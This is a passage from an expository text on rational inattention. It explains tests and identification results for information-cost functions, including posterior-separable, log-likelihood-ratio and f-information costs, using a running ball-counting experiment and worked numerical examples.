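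Data from an experiment that varies only the prior always pass Denti's test, because moving posteriors between identical menus never changes the total payoff. One of Dean and Neligh's experiments has this design. Its data can still violate Locally Invariant Posteriors, because Caplin, Dean and Leahy require $c$ to be strictly convex, while Denti also allows $c$ to have straight segments, along which many posteriors can be equally good.

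### Costs that depend only on averages

In some problems the state is a number and payoffs depend only on its expected value. Suppose a ticket earns one point for each red ball above 50 and loses one point for each red ball short of 50. To decide whether to accept it, a participant needs only the expected number of red balls. Mensch and Malik (2024) ask in *Posterior-Mean Separable Costs of Information Acquisition* when the information cost can also depend on this expected value alone. A cost proportional to the expected reduction in variance is one example.

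Their test reassigns the revealed expected values instead of whole posteriors, so the observer needs only one number for each action. It is stricter than Denti's test. Under such a cost, a posterior that puts equal probability on 47 and 53 red balls costs the same as one that puts equal probability on 49 and 51, because the expected number is 50 in both cases.

The reassignment must also respect a limit, because some distributions of expected values would require more information than the state contains. This limit binds where a participant has already separated low counts from high counts perfectly, and Mensch and Malik allow only comparisons that keep it binding there. With two states, the expected value determines the posterior, so the ball task cannot distinguish their class from Denti's.

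### Log-likelihood-ratio costs

Luciano Pomatto, Philipp Strack and Omer Tamuz proposed a cost under which some states can be harder to tell apart than others. In the form that Lipnowski and Ravid give, it is posterior-separable at a fixed prior, with

$$c(\mu)=\sum_{\omega,\omega'}\beta_{\omega\omega'}\frac{\mu(\omega)}{\mu_0(\omega)}\ln\frac{\mu(\omega)}{\mu(\omega')}$$

minus its value at the prior. The coefficient $\beta_{\omega\omega'}$ is the price of evidence that favours $\omega$ over $\omega'$ when $\omega$ is true, with evidence measured by the expected logarithm of the likelihood ratio. An observer can set a high price for telling 49 from 51 and a low one for telling 47 from 53. A participant can then be more accurate at 47 than at 49 although the payoffs are the same, which mutual information rules out.

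This flexibility doesn't help with the four rewards. With two equally likely states and the same $\beta$ in both directions, information that is right with probability $q$ costs $2\beta(2q-1)\ln(q/(1-q))$. Setting the slope of this cost equal to the reward gives a $\beta$ of about 0.85, 5.2, 8.6 and 9.8 for the four rows. The slope is only 65% higher at an accuracy of 0.75 than at 0.67, so a single $\beta$ fits only slightly better than a single $\theta$.

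The prior appears in the formula, so the posteriors can shift when the prior changes. The shift is small in the ball task: with $\beta$ fitted to the 40-point accuracy, raising the prior from 0.5 to 0.6 moves the lower posterior from 0.29 to 0.30 and leaves the upper one at 0.71. An experimenter would need very many rounds to distinguish this from the fixed posteriors implied by a mutual-information cost.

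### f-information

Bloedel and colleagues introduce *f-information*, a family of costs that contains every posterior-separable cost and many others. Each state has a probability distribution over signals. The cost is the distance, measured by a convex function $f$, from these distributions to the single reference distribution closest to all of them. If each signal is equally likely in every state, the cost is zero.

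The simplest version, *Csiszár information*, treats all states alike. In terms of the choice rule, its cost is

$$\kappa(s)=\min_\alpha\sum_a\alpha_a\sum_\omega\mu_0(\omega)\,\phi\!\left(\frac{s_a(\omega)}{\alpha_a}\right),$$

where $\phi$ is convex and $\phi(1)=0$. For actions that the agent takes in state $\omega$, optimal behaviour satisfies

$$\phi'\!\left(\frac{s_a(\omega)}{\alpha_a}\right)=u_a(\omega)-\lambda(\omega),$$

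where $\lambda(\omega)$ makes the probabilities in each state sum to one. If $\phi(t)=\theta(t\ln t-t+1)$, then $\phi'(t)=\theta\ln t$, $\alpha_a$ equals $p_a$, and the condition reduces to Matějka and McKay's formula.

In the ball task, the condition becomes $\phi'(2q)-\phi'(2-2q)=r$. A suitable $\phi$ can match any accuracies that rise with the reward from one half towards one, so Csiszár information can fit all four rows. Testing it requires tasks with different numbers of states. Let $x$ be a participant's accuracy divided by the accuracy of blind guessing, and let $y$ be the error rate divided by that of blind guessing. Bloedel and colleagues show that the reward that produces a given $x$ and $y$ must be a function of $x$ minus a function of $y$. A given change in $x$, with $y$ held fixed, must therefore change the required reward by the same amount at every $y$. The original ball task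 cannot test this because $x$ and $y$ always add to 2.

Adding a button with a sure payment is a simpler way to distinguish Csiszár information from posterior-separable costs. Suppose $\phi(t)=20(t-1)^2$ and a correct guess earns 40 points. Without the button, the participant is right 75% of the time and earns 30 points at an information cost of 5, for a net payoff of 25. Always pressing a button that pays a sure 25 gives the same net payoff, but the participant can do slightly better by pressing it 53% of the time and otherwise guessing with 77% accuracy. This earns 27.66 points at a cost of 2.58, for a net payoff of 25.08. Mixing helps because it costs less than the average of its parts. Guessing with 77% accuracy costs 5.69 by itself, and 47% of that is 2.67, which is more than 2.58.

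With this $\phi$, the participant uses all three buttons whenever the sure payment is between about 24.7 and 25.4. Under a posterior-separable cost, they could use all three at only one payment. If all three actions touch the same line, the participant does equally well with the two guesses alone, so the sure button adds nothing to the value of the menu. But raising the payment on a button that the participant sometimes presses must add value. An observer who sees the participant use all three buttons at two different sure payments can therefore reject every posterior-separable cost.

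Csiszár information still requires equal accuracy at 47 and 49 red balls. Bloedel and colleagues suggest variants in which the agent first sorts states by a few attributes and then learns about those attributes, so that similar states are harder to tell apart. The table compares the simpler costs.

| Behaviour in the ball task | Mutual information | Log-likelihood ratio | Some posterior-separable cost | Csiszár information |
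|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of 67%, 71%, 72% and 75% at the four rewards | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Higher accuracy at 47 red balls than at 49, with equal payoffs | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| All three buttons in use at two different sure payments | No | No | No | Yes |

### Asking people to choose between menus

Before participants learn anything, an experimenter can also ask them which menu they would like to face. In *Posterior-Separable Costs and Menu Preferences*, de Oliveira and Mensch (2026) consider an agent whose choices among menus can be explained by some cost of information. They show that these choices satisfy two further conditions exactly when the cost is posterior-separable and smooth enough for every menu to have only one supporting plane.

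The *Ignorance Equivalence* condition requires that every menu be matched by a single action that the agent values as much as the menu and that adds no value when included in it. With a mutual information cost, a reward of 5 and a $\theta$ of 7.06, this action is a sure payment of 2.93. An experimenter could find the smallest sure payment a participant would accept in place of the two guesses, then offer to add that payment to the menu as a third button. If the condition holds, the participant should not be willing to pay for the addition.

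The participant with Csiszár information fails this test. A menu of the two guesses is worth 25, and so is a sure payment of 25, but a menu of all three actions is worth 25.08. Replacing the sure payment with an action that has the same average payoff but pays more in one state than in the other doesn't change the result, because the larger menu is then worth at least as much as before.

The other condition, *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives*, says that if the agent values each of two overlapping menus no more than the actions they share, then the combined menu must also be worth no more than those shared actions. Suppose a participant would pay nothing to add a red button to the two guesses, and nothing to add a green one. Each button's net payoff then stays on or below the plane for the two guesses, so adding both buttons is also worth nothing. An experimenter can test this from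 a participant's willingness to pay, without estimating how often they choose each action in each state.

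## When the cost is known and the payoffs are not, with finitely many states

Mutual information fails on the ball data because no single cost parameter $\theta$ fits the choices at both the 5-point and 95-point rewards. An observer who saw the same choices without knowing the rewards would not have this evidence against it, because some payoffs fit both rows with $\theta=1$. The 5-point row is exactly optimal if choosing $a_1$ rather than $a_2$ gains 0.764 when 49 balls are red and loses 0.687 when 51 are. The 95-point row is exactly optimal if it gains 1.146 and loses 1.065. The observer could therefore conclude that the stakes rose by about half, when the reward actually rose nineteenfold.

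Lipnowski and Ravid study which choice rules are optimal for at least one payoff function when the cost is fixed and the agent faces a single menu. With finitely many states, nearly every rule that is feasible under that cost is optimal for some payoff function.

### Payoffs as slopes of the cost

If the two states are equally likely, each correct guess earns $r$, and the participant is right with probability $q$ in either state, then $q$ alone describes behaviour. As before, ignoring the screen costs 0, glancing costs 6 and counting costs 22. Plotted against $q$, the cost rises in a straight line with slope 20 from 0 at $q=0.5$ to 6 at $q=0.8$, and then in a straight line with slope 80 to 22 at $q=1$.

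The participant chooses $q$ to maximize $rq-\kappa(q)$. An accuracy $q$ is optimal exactly when the line of slope $r$ through $(q,\kappa(q))$ never rises above the graph of $\kappa$. If the line were above the graph at another accuracy, moving there would add more to the payoff than to the cost. The slope of a line that stays on or below the graph in this way is a *subgradient* of $\kappa$ at $q$.

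At an accuracy of 0.67, only a line of slope 20 stays below the graph, so this accuracy is optimal only at a reward of 20, the reward found earlier to make ignoring the screen and glancing equally good. At 0.8, where the graph has a kink, a line of any slope from 20 to 80 stays below the graph. At 1, a line of any slope of at least 80 does, because the graph ends there.

The same reasoning applies to any finite number of states and actions. A rule $s$ is optimal for payoffs $u$ if its net payoff is at least that of every other rule $t$. Rearranging this inequality gives

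$$\kappa(t)\;\ge\;\kappa(s)+\sum_\omega\mu_0(\omega)\sum_a u_a(\omega)\,[t_a(\omega)-s_a(\omega)]\quad\text{for every } t.$$

The right side is a plane that touches the graph of $\kappa$ at $s$, and the payoffs determine its slope. So *payoffs $u$ make $s$ optimal exactly when $u$ is a subgradient of $\kappa$ at $s$*, and $s$ is rationalizable exactly when $\kappa$ has at least one subgradient there.

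With two states and two actions, a rule is a point in a square, and its coordinates are the probabilities of choosing the first action in each state. Lipnowski and Ravid draw the mutual information cost as a surface above this square. The surface is lowest along the diagonal, where the agent acts the same way in both states and so needs no information. It rises towards the two corners where the action reveals the state. A level plane, which corresponds to equal payoffs for both actions, touches the surface along the whole diagonal. Unequal payoffs tilt the plane, and it then usually touches the surface at a single point off the diagonal.

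### Why nearly every affordable rule passes

Lipnowski and Ravid's Proposition 1 implies that, with finitely many states, every rule in the relative interior of the finite-cost set is rationalizable. A rule is in the *relative interior* if it can move slightly toward or directly away from any other rule in the set without leaving the set. The word "relative" matters when the cost forces some probabilities to be equal. For the earlier agent who can learn only whether fewer than 50 balls are red, a rule that takes $a_1$ with probability 0.75 at 47 and 49 and 0.30 at 51 and 53 is in the relative interior, because both probabilities can move up or down.

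The proof relies on a standard fact about convex functions. The points on or above the graph of $\kappa$ form a convex set with $(s,\kappa(s))$ on its boundary, so some plane through that point has the whole set on one side. If the plane is vertical, it has no slope. When $s$ is a relatively interior rule, some such plane is not vertical, because a vertical plane that cut through the finite-cost set would leave finite-cost rules on both sides.

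A rule on the edge of the finite-cost set may have no supporting payoffs, but rules arbitrarily close to it do. Mixing it with a small share $\varepsilon$ of an interior rule gives another interior rule and changes no choice probability by more than $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is small enough, finite data cannot reliably distinguish the two rules. Suppose a participant guesses correctly in all 50 rounds. Perfect accuracy is never optimal under a mutual-information cost, but 99.9% accuracy is optimal when a correct guess is worth $6.9\,\theta$, and a person with that accuracy has a 95% chance of making no mistake in 50 rounds.

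An observer who knows the cost function but not the payoffs can reject that cost function only by finding behaviour that has infinite cost under it. The same is true if the observer knows only that the cost function belongs to some class. The class can explain behaviour arbitrarily close to any choice rule that has finite cost under at least one of its members.

### Working out the payoffs

For posterior-separable costs, Caplin, Dean and Leahy had already shown how to construct the payoffs, starting from the supporting plane of the previous section. When the payoffs are unknown, the observer can shift and tilt each action's gross payoff until its net payoff touches the plane at the action's revealed posterior.

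The simplest choice is a level plane at height zero. Each chosen action's gross payoff is then the line, or the plane with more than two states, that is tangent to the cost $c$ at that action's revealed posterior. Since $c$ is convex, it never falls below its tangent, so the net payoff is zero at the revealed posterior and at most zero elsewhere. The action's payoff in state $\omega$ is the height of the tangent where $\omega$ is certain. Unchosen actions can have payoffs low enough to keep their net payoffs below the plane.

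For mutual information, the tangent at $\mu_a$ has height $\theta\ln[\mu_a(\omega)/\mu_0(\omega)]$ where $\omega$ is certain. By Bayes' rule this is

$$u_a(\omega)=\theta\ln\frac{s_a(\omega)}{p_a}.$$

Suppose two states are equally likely, $\theta=1$, and an agent takes action 1 with probability 0.8 in $\omega_1$ and 0.3 in $\omega_2$, and action 0 otherwise. The overall probabilities of the actions are 0.55 and 0.45, so the payoffs are

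$$u_1(\omega_1)=\ln\frac{0.8}{0.55}=0.375,\qquad u_1(\omega_2)=\ln\frac{0.3}{0.55}=-0.606,$$

$$u_0(\omega_1)=\ln\frac{0.2}{0.45}=-0.811,\qquad u_0(\omega_2)=\ln\frac{0.7}{0.45}=0.442.$$

With these payoffs, the agent earns 0.133 before costs and the information costs 0.133, so the net payoff is zero. Always taking action 1 would yield $-0.116$, and always taking action 0 would yield $-0.185$. Learning the state for certain would earn 0.408 but cost 0.693, for a net payoff of $-0.285$. No other rule has a net payoff above zero.

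These payoffs are unique up to an amount $\lambda(\omega)$ added to the payoffs of both actions in state $\omega$. Giving the agent 10 extra points whenever the state is $\omega_1$ changes neither which action is better nor the value of information. The observer can therefore recover the gain from taking action 1 rather than action 0, which is 1.186 in $\omega_1$ and $-1.048$ in $\omega_2$, but not whether the agent prefers to be in $\omega_1$ or $\omega_2$.

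The choices also do not identify $\theta$. Scaling the information cost and all the payoffs by the same positive factor leaves behaviour unchanged, so a rule that is optimal at one positive $\theta$ is optimal at any other with suitably rescaled payoffs.

Caplin, Dean and Leahy's construction extends beyond posterior-separable costs. Denti writes the agent's problem under any posterior-separable cost as a convex program over choice rules, so standard Lagrange multiplier methods apply. Lipnowski and Ravid show that the same optimality conditions hold for a smooth cost once the observer replaces it with its best posterior-separable approximation near the revealed policy. For example, if the cost is the square of mutual information and the revealed policy has mutual information 0.133, small changes to the policy cost $2\times0.133\approx0.265$ times as much as under mutual information, and the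 supporting payoffs shrink in the same proportion.

The table gives payoffs that make the same choices optimal under three costs. The quadratic cost is again the expected value of $\sum_\omega\mu(\omega)^2$ minus its value at the prior.

| Information cost | Action 1 in $\omega_1$ | Action 1 in $\omega_2$ | Action 0 in $\omega_1$ | Action 0 in $\omega_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, $\theta=1$ | 0.375 | −0.606 | −0.811 | 0.442 |
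| Square of mutual information | 0.099 | −0.161 | −0.215 | 0.117 |
| Quadratic | 0.351 | −0.558 | −0.710 | 0.401 |

The last row is the quadratic scoring rule from the earlier sections minus 0.5. An observer who sees only the choice rule, and not the payoffs, cannot distinguish among the three costs.

### When an action rules out a state

At the edge of the finite-cost set, whether any payoffs can produce the choice rule depends on the cost. Suppose the agent takes action 1 with probability 0.5 in $\omega_1$ and never in $\omega_2$. The revealed posterior after action 1 then puts no weight on $\omega_2$. Under mutual information, the formula would require a payoff of $\ln 0$ for action 1 in $\omega_2$, so no finite payoffs can produce this rule.

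Under mutual information, an agent who ever takes an action must take it with positive probability in every state. For example, in the ball task with $\theta=1$ and a reward of 5, a participant who is always right could save 0.0079 in information costs by being wrong in one round in a thousand, and would lose only 0.0050 in rewards. A larger reward lowers the best error rate, but never to zero. With reward $r$ and a small error rate $\varepsilon$, the saving is at least $\varepsilon\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ and the loss is $r\varepsilon$, so the saving is larger once $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ exceeds $r$. Lipnowski and Ravid prove that actions must have this property under every cost that falls infinitely steeply as the agent starts to give up information that rules out a state.

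The quadratic cost has no such steepness. It belongs to a family that Caplin, Dean and Leahy build from the entropies of Constantino Tsallis,

$$\frac{1}{\sigma-1}\Big(1-\sum_\omega\mu(\omega)^\sigma\Big),$$

with $\sigma=2$. In the ball task, the cost of being right with probability $q$ is $2(q-0.5)^2$, whose slope reaches only 2 at full accuracy. Any reward of at least 2 therefore makes full accuracy optimal.

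The rule that never takes action 1 in $\omega_2$ is also optimal under this cost for suitable payoffs. Its revealed posteriors are 1 and 1/3, and the tangents there give action 1 payoffs of 0.5 in $\omega_1$ and $-1.5$ in $\omega_2$, and action 0 payoffs of $-0.389$ and 0.278. The observer learns less about payoffs from such a rule than from one in the interior. Since the agent never takes action 1 in $\omega_2$, it would behave the same way if that action paid $-100$ there instead of $-1.5$. Lipnowski and Ravid's general formula for smooth costs allows for this by subtracting an unknown non-negative amount from an action's payoff in each state where the agent never takes it.

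When $\sigma$ is between 0 and 1, certainty has a finite cost but the slope is infinite, so behaviour at the edge is the same as under mutual information, the limit as $\sigma$ approaches 1. When $\sigma$ is below 0, ruling out a state has an infinite cost, as it does under the log-likelihood-ratio cost when all its coefficients are positive.

If information is free, an agent takes both actions in both states only if the two actions give the same payoff in each state. The same is true when information is free up to a capacity limit and the agent stays below that limit. For example, the 5-point row requires 0.087 bits, so a participant with 0.1 bits of free information can produce it with capacity to spare. If one guess were better than the other in either state, the participant would use some of the spare capacity to guess better. The row is therefore rationalizable, but only with payoffs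 that make the two guesses equally good in each state.

The following table compares four costs in the ball task when both correct guesses earn the same reward.

| Information cost | Reward at which 70% accuracy is optimal | Cost of full accuracy | Rewards at which full accuracy is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, $\theta=1$ | 0.85 | 0.69 | None |
| Quadratic | 0.80 | 0.50 | 2 or more |
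| Log-likelihood ratio, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.72 | Infinite | None |
| Free information | 0, by indifference | 0 | 0 or more |

### Ruling out explanations by indifference

An observer usually cannot reject a cost by dismissing explanations that rely on indifference as coincidences, an approach suggested by the case of free information. Lipnowski and Ravid's Theorem 1 shows that, under three assumptions, every affordable rule has another rule arbitrarily close to it that is the *only* optimal rule for some payoffs. With finitely many states, small changes in those payoffs still leave a single optimal rule close to the original one.

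One assumption is that more information always costs strictly more. Suppose that two rules, $s$ and $t$, are both optimal for the same payoffs. Mixing them gives the average of their gross payoffs. If some action that both rules use has different revealed posteriors under $s$ and $t$, the mixture costs strictly less than the average of their costs, like the earlier mixture of the 5- and 95-point rows. The mixture then has a higher net payoff than either rule, so neither could have been optimal. Each action that both rules use must therefore have the same revealed posterior under both.

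In the worked example, the revealed posteriors are 0.727 after action 1 and 0.222 after action 0. They average to the prior of 0.5 only if the agent takes action 1 with probability 0.55. No other rule has these posteriors, so this rule is the only optimal one. With two actions and a strictly increasing cost, the optimal rule is unique whenever optimal behaviour depends on the state.

The theorem also assumes at least as many states as actions. Suppose the ball task has a third button with a sure payment, and a participant presses the three buttons at posteriors of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The participant could press them with probabilities 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, or 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40, and the posteriors would average to 0.5 either way. Under mutual information with $\theta=1$, all three buttons are in use at these posteriors if a correct guess pays 0.847 and the sure button pays 0.511. All probabilities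 that make the posteriors average to 0.5 then give the same net payoff of 0.511.

Changing the payoffs cannot remove this tie. Under a posterior-separable cost, the net payoff is a weighted average over posteriors, so if one way of shifting the weights lowered it, the opposite shift would raise it. So no rule that uses all three buttons can be uniquely optimal. With a third state, the posteriors lie in a triangle, and if three posteriors are not on one line, only one set of weights averages them to the prior.

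The remaining assumption is that the finite-cost set is not flat, meaning that it contains some rule and every rule with nearly the same choice probabilities. The agent who learns only whether fewer than 50 balls are red fails this assumption, and a menu of three actions leads to the same ties for this agent as in a task with two states. The assumption holds if the agent has a finite-cost signal that reveals the state with some small probability and otherwise reveals nothing.

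Lipnowski and Ravid also show that the conclusion holds without these assumptions if the agent can feasibly learn something and the cost is strictly convex, meaning that mixing two different policies always costs less than the average of their costs. Having more actions than states is then not a problem, because the net payoff is no longer a simple average over posteriors.

### Restricting the payoffs

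The payoffs needed to reconcile a cost with the data may be implausible. Suppose the screen shows 47, 49, 51 or 53 red balls with equal probability, and a participant is right 75% of the time at 47 and 53 but 70% of the time at 49 and 51. A mutual-information cost cannot produce these accuracies if payoffs are equal across states. If payoffs can differ and $\theta=1$, the accuracies are optimal when a correct guess is worth 1.10 at 47 and 53 and 0.85 at 49 and 51. An experimenter who paid the same reward in all four cases would rightly reject this explanation and conclude that the cost is wrong.

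Counting the unknowns also makes the result less surprising. With $n$ states and $m$ actions, a choice rule contains $n(m-1)$ independent probabilities, and unrestricted payoffs contain $n(m-1)$ differences between actions, one for each probability the observer has to explain.

The objection is sound for experiments with known rewards, where the previous section's tests apply. It is weaker when the observer must infer the payoffs from the same choices. A rejection of mutual information then depends entirely on the observer's assumptions about payoffs, and Lipnowski and Ravid's result shows that some such assumption is unavoidable with a single menu.

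Often the observer knows something about payoffs, though not their exact values. Lipnowski and Ravid give a test for this case. Let $V$ be the set of payoff functions that the observer considers possible, and suppose it is closed, bounded and convex. Some payoff function in $V$ makes an affordable rule $s$ optimal exactly when, for every affordable alternative $t$,

$$\kappa'(s;t)\;\ge\;\min_{u\in V}\;\sum_\omega\mu_0(\omega)\sum_a u_a(\omega)\,[t_a(\omega)-s_a(\omega)],$$

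where $\kappa'(s;t)$ is the rate at which the cost changes as the agent starts to move from $s$ towards $t$. The right side is the smallest gain in gross payoff, or the largest loss, that any payoff function in $V$ attaches to the move. If the condition fails for some $t$, the agent would want to move towards $t$ whichever of these payoffs it had.

Passing the test is also enough, though this is less obvious because the payoff function that justifies rejecting an alternative might differ across alternatives. Since $V$ and $\kappa$ are convex, a minimax theorem guarantees that one payoff function in $V$ justifies rejecting all of them.

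The agent in the earlier example takes action 1 with probability 0.8 in $\omega_1$ and 0.3 in $\omega_2$, and the hypothesized cost is mutual information with $\theta=1$. If the observer knows that every payoff is between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, the observer can reject this cost. Lowering the probability of 0.8 to 0.79 would reduce the information cost by about 0.0058. It would change the action in 1% of cases in a state that occurs half the time, and each change could lose at most 1, so the expected loss could not exceed 0.0050. If payoffs could range from $-0.593$ to $0.593$, the rule would pass the test, because the required gain of 1.186 in $\omega_1$ would fit within the bounds.

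When the cost is smooth and the agent takes every action with positive probability in every state, the observer doesn't need to compare the choices with alternatives. The observer can compute the payoffs from the choices and check whether adding some $\lambda(\omega)$ in each state puts them in $V$. For example, suppose the observer knows only that the gain from taking a higher action rather than a lower one never falls as the state rises. Under mutual information with two actions, this gain is $\theta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the higher action's probability to the lower's in that state, minus a constant. The choices therefore pass the test exactly when this ratio never falls as the state rises. Bhatt derived the same condition from other assumptions.

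Lipnowski and Ravid also consider an observer who knows the basic payoffs but not an extra payment attached to each action. They use this case to ask whether an employer could bring about a given choice rule by paying for actions. The extra payment can also represent a preference for one of the buttons. In the example, suppose each correct guess pays 1 and action 1 brings an unknown bonus $b$. The gain from action 1 is then $1+b$ in $\omega_1$ and $-1+b$ in $\omega_2$. To match 1.186 and $-1.048$, $b$ would have to equal both 0.186 and $-0.048$, so no bonus explains the choices. If each correct guess paid 1.117, a bonus of 0.069 would explain them.

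Unlike differences in $\theta$, such a bonus can account for participants choosing $a_1$ more than half the time in the ball data. Fitting the pooled 5-point row exactly requires a $\theta$ of 6.9 and a bonus of 0.26 points for $a_1$, and fitting the 95-point row requires a $\theta$ of 86 and a bonus of 3.5 points. The bonus is less than 6% of the reward in both cases, but $\theta$ still has to rise more than twelvefold.

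## What changes when there are infinitely many states

In the ball task the state is one of a few numbers. Suppose instead that the screen shows a single coloured area, and the state $\omega$ is the share of it that is red. All shares between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The agent still has two actions, 1 and 0. With infinitely many states, an observer who knows the cost but not the payoffs can no longer always find payoffs that make a given finite-cost rule optimal, even if the rule is far from the edge of the finite-cost set. However, the observer can always find payoffs that make another, almost identical rule optimal.

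### Choice rules and payoffs as functions

A choice rule now gives each action a function $s_a(\omega)$ with values between 0 and 1. Two rules that differ only on a set of states with probability zero count as the same rule, because no data could tell them apart. Lipnowski and Ravid allow any payoff function $u_a(\omega)$ that is *integrable*, meaning that the average of $|u_a(\omega)|$ over the prior is finite. The expected payoff

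$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_a u_a(\omega)\,s_a(\omega)\Big]$$

is then finite for every choice rule, since the probabilities are bounded. Payoffs can be unbounded as long as extreme values are rare enough. A payoff of $\ln\omega$ falls without limit as $\omega$ approaches 0, but its average is $-1$. A payoff of $-1/\omega$ has an average of minus infinity, so an agent who always took that action would expect an infinite loss.

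As before, a rule is optimal for given payoffs exactly when those payoffs are a subgradient of the cost $\kappa$ at that rule. With infinitely many states, the subgradient must also be an integrable function.

### Why the finite-state proof breaks

With finitely many states, every rule in the relative interior of the finite-cost set is rationalizable. This fails with a continuum of states. Suppose that the cost of information is the greatest difference, between any two states, in the probability of receiving any given collection of signals. This cost is convex, and more information never costs less. With two actions it gives

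$$\kappa(s)=\sup_\omega s_1(\omega)-\inf_\omega s_1(\omega).$$

The rule $s_1(\omega)=0.25+0.5\,\omega$ costs 0.5. Every rule has a finite cost here, and this one stays between 0.25 and 0.75, so moving it slightly towards or away from any other rule gives another rule with finite cost.

No payoffs make this rule optimal. Let $d(\omega)$ be the gain from taking action 1 rather than action 0. If the agent slightly raises or lowers $s_1$ on some set of states between 0.01 and 0.99, the highest and lowest probabilities stay the same, and so does the cost. If $d$ had a nonzero average on that set, one of these changes would raise the payoff. So the average must be zero on every such set, and the same argument works for states closer to the ends. This means $d$ is zero in almost every state, and the agent would do better to ignore the screen and save 0.5.

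The graph of $\kappa$ does have a supporting plane at this rule, but the plane's slope depends only on the choice probabilities arbitrarily close to $\omega=0$ and $\omega=1$. The slope acts like a payoff concentrated on those two states, each of which has probability zero, so no integrable function can represent it.

Nearby rules do not have this problem. If we raise $s_1$ to 0.26 wherever it is lower and cut it to 0.74 wherever it is higher, the rule becomes flat below $\omega=0.02$ and above $\omega=0.98$. Suppose action 1 gains 50 in the top 2% of states, loses 50 in the bottom 2%, and makes no difference elsewhere. The gain from any rule is its average probability of action 1 in the top states minus its average in the bottom states. This gain never exceeds the rule's cost, and the two are equal for the flattened rule, so the flattened rule is optimal.

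The tangent construction for posterior-separable costs is also no longer guaranteed to work. It requires the convex function $c$ to have a subgradient at each revealed posterior. With finitely many states, $c$ has one at every point in the relative interior of the set of posteriors where $c$ is finite. With a continuum of states, this relative interior can be empty. Under mutual information with $\theta=1$, for example, the posterior with density $\tfrac12\omega^{-1/2}$ has a finite cost of 0.307. Moving from the uniform prior away from this posterior by any share $\delta>0$ gives a density of $1+\delta-\tfrac{\delta}{2}\omega^{-1/2}$, which is negative near $\omega=0$, so even the prior is not in the relative interior. $c$ can still have a subgradient at a particular posterior, as it does at the prior, but we have to check each case.

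### Every affordable rule has a rationalizable neighbour

Lipnowski and Ravid show in Proposition 1 that the rationalizable rules are *uniformly dense* in the set of finite-cost rules. For any finite-cost rule $s$ and any $\varepsilon>0$, there is a rationalizable rule whose action probabilities all differ from those of $s$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in almost every state.

The proof works with payoffs instead of costs. Let $V(u)$ be the highest net payoff the agent can get when the payoffs are $u$. This function is convex and continuous, and it determines the cost of every rule:

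$$\kappa(s)=\sup_u\big\{\mathbb E[u\cdot s]-V(u)\big\},$$

where $u\cdot s$ is short for $\sum_a u_a s_a$. If $\kappa(s)$ is finite, some integrable payoffs bring the right side within $\eta$ of the left, for any $\eta>0$ we like. Rearranging, we find that $s$ earns within $\eta$ of the best possible net payoff under $u$. Every affordable rule is therefore nearly optimal for some payoffs.

A 1965 theorem by Arne Brøndsted and Ralph Tyrrell Rockafellar shows that a near-optimal rule is close to one that is exactly optimal for slightly different payoffs. If $s$ is within $\eta$ of optimal for $u$, then some rule $s'$ is exactly optimal for some payoffs $u'$, where $s'$ differs from $s$ by at most $\sqrt\eta$ in any state and $u'$ differs from $u$ by at most $\sqrt\eta$ on average. In the version that Lipnowski and Ravid use, $u'$ is an integrable function, which rules out supporting planes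 like the one in the last example. This version does not require the cost to be smooth, so it also covers costs with kinks.

Their Theorem 1, on rules that are the only optimal choice for some payoffs, also holds here. It requires at least as many states as actions, which is always true with infinitely many states and finitely many actions.

### A rule that uses both actions everywhere and still fails

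Mutual information also has affordable rules that no admissible payoffs support. Let $\theta=1$ and

$$s_1(\omega)=e^{-1/\omega}.$$

The agent takes action 1 with probability 0.37 at $\omega=1$, 0.14 at $\omega=0.5$ and 0.000045 at $\omega=0.1$. The overall probability of action 1 is $p_1=0.148$. The cost is 0.073, below the maximum of $\ln 2=0.693$ for a choice between two actions. With finitely many states, any rule that takes both actions with positive probability in every state is rationalizable under mutual information.

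To see what the payoffs would have to be, write the cost as

$$\kappa(s)=\mathbb E[\varphi(s_1(\omega))]-\varphi(p_1),\qquad \varphi(x)=x\ln x+(1-x)\ln(1-x).$$

Suppose some integrable payoffs make $s$ optimal, and again let $d(\omega)$ be the gain from action 1. Choose any $\delta>0$ and any set $B$ of states between $\delta$ and 1. On $B$ the probability of action 1 lies between $e^{-1/\delta}$ and $e^{-1}$, so the agent can raise or lower it slightly. If the agent changes it by a small amount $h$ throughout $B$, the expected gross payoff changes by $h\,\mathbb E[\mathbf 1_B\,d]$, where $\mathbf 1_B$ is 1 on $B$ and 0 elsewhere. The cost changes, to first order, by $h\,\mathbb E[\mathbf 1_B\,m]$, where

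$$m(\omega)=\ln\frac{s_1(\omega)}{1-s_1(\omega)}-\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}.$$

Since $h$ can have either sign, the two changes must be equal. This holds for every set $B$ above $\delta$, so $d=m$ in almost every state above $\delta$. As $\delta$ can be as small as we like, $d=m$ in almost every state. For this rule,

$$m(\omega)=1.746-\ln\!\big(e^{1/\omega}-1\big),$$

which is 1.21 at $\omega=1$, $-8.25$ at 0.1 and $-98.25$ at 0.01. Near zero it behaves like $-1/\omega$, so its average is minus infinity. This contradicts the assumption that the payoffs were integrable, and no admissible payoffs rationalize the rule.

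Suppose instead that the probability of action 1 cannot fall below 0.01. The rule becomes $t_1(\omega)=\max(e^{-1/\omega},\,0.01)$, which differs from the old one only when $\omega$ is below 0.217, and never by more than 0.01. The overall probability of action 1 is $q_1=0.150$. The required gain is now 1.19 at $\omega=1$ and never falls below $-2.86$.

We can check directly that $t$ is optimal. Let $q_a$ be the overall probability of action $a$ under $t$, and set $u_a(\omega)=\ln[t_a(\omega)/q_a]$, which is bounded. If the agent uses another rule $r$ with overall probabilities $\bar r_a$, the net payoff is

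$$\sum_a \mathbb E\left[r_a(\omega)\,\ln\frac{t_a(\omega)/q_a}{r_a(\omega)/\bar r_a}\right].$$

The average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, so the term for action $a$ is at most $\bar r_a\ln\mathbb E[t_a(\omega)/q_a]=\bar r_a\ln 1=0$. Under $t$ every term is zero, so no rule does better than $t$. The same proof works for a floor at any $\varepsilon$ below $e^{-1}$.

With these payoffs, the original rule $e^{-1/\omega}$ earns only 0.0016 less than $t$. The original rule is nearly optimal for some payoffs but exactly optimal for none. An observer would find it very hard to tell such rules apart, because with a floor of 0.001 the agent takes action 1 only about 0.13 more times in 1,000 rounds than under the original rule.

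### Rules that need unbounded payoffs

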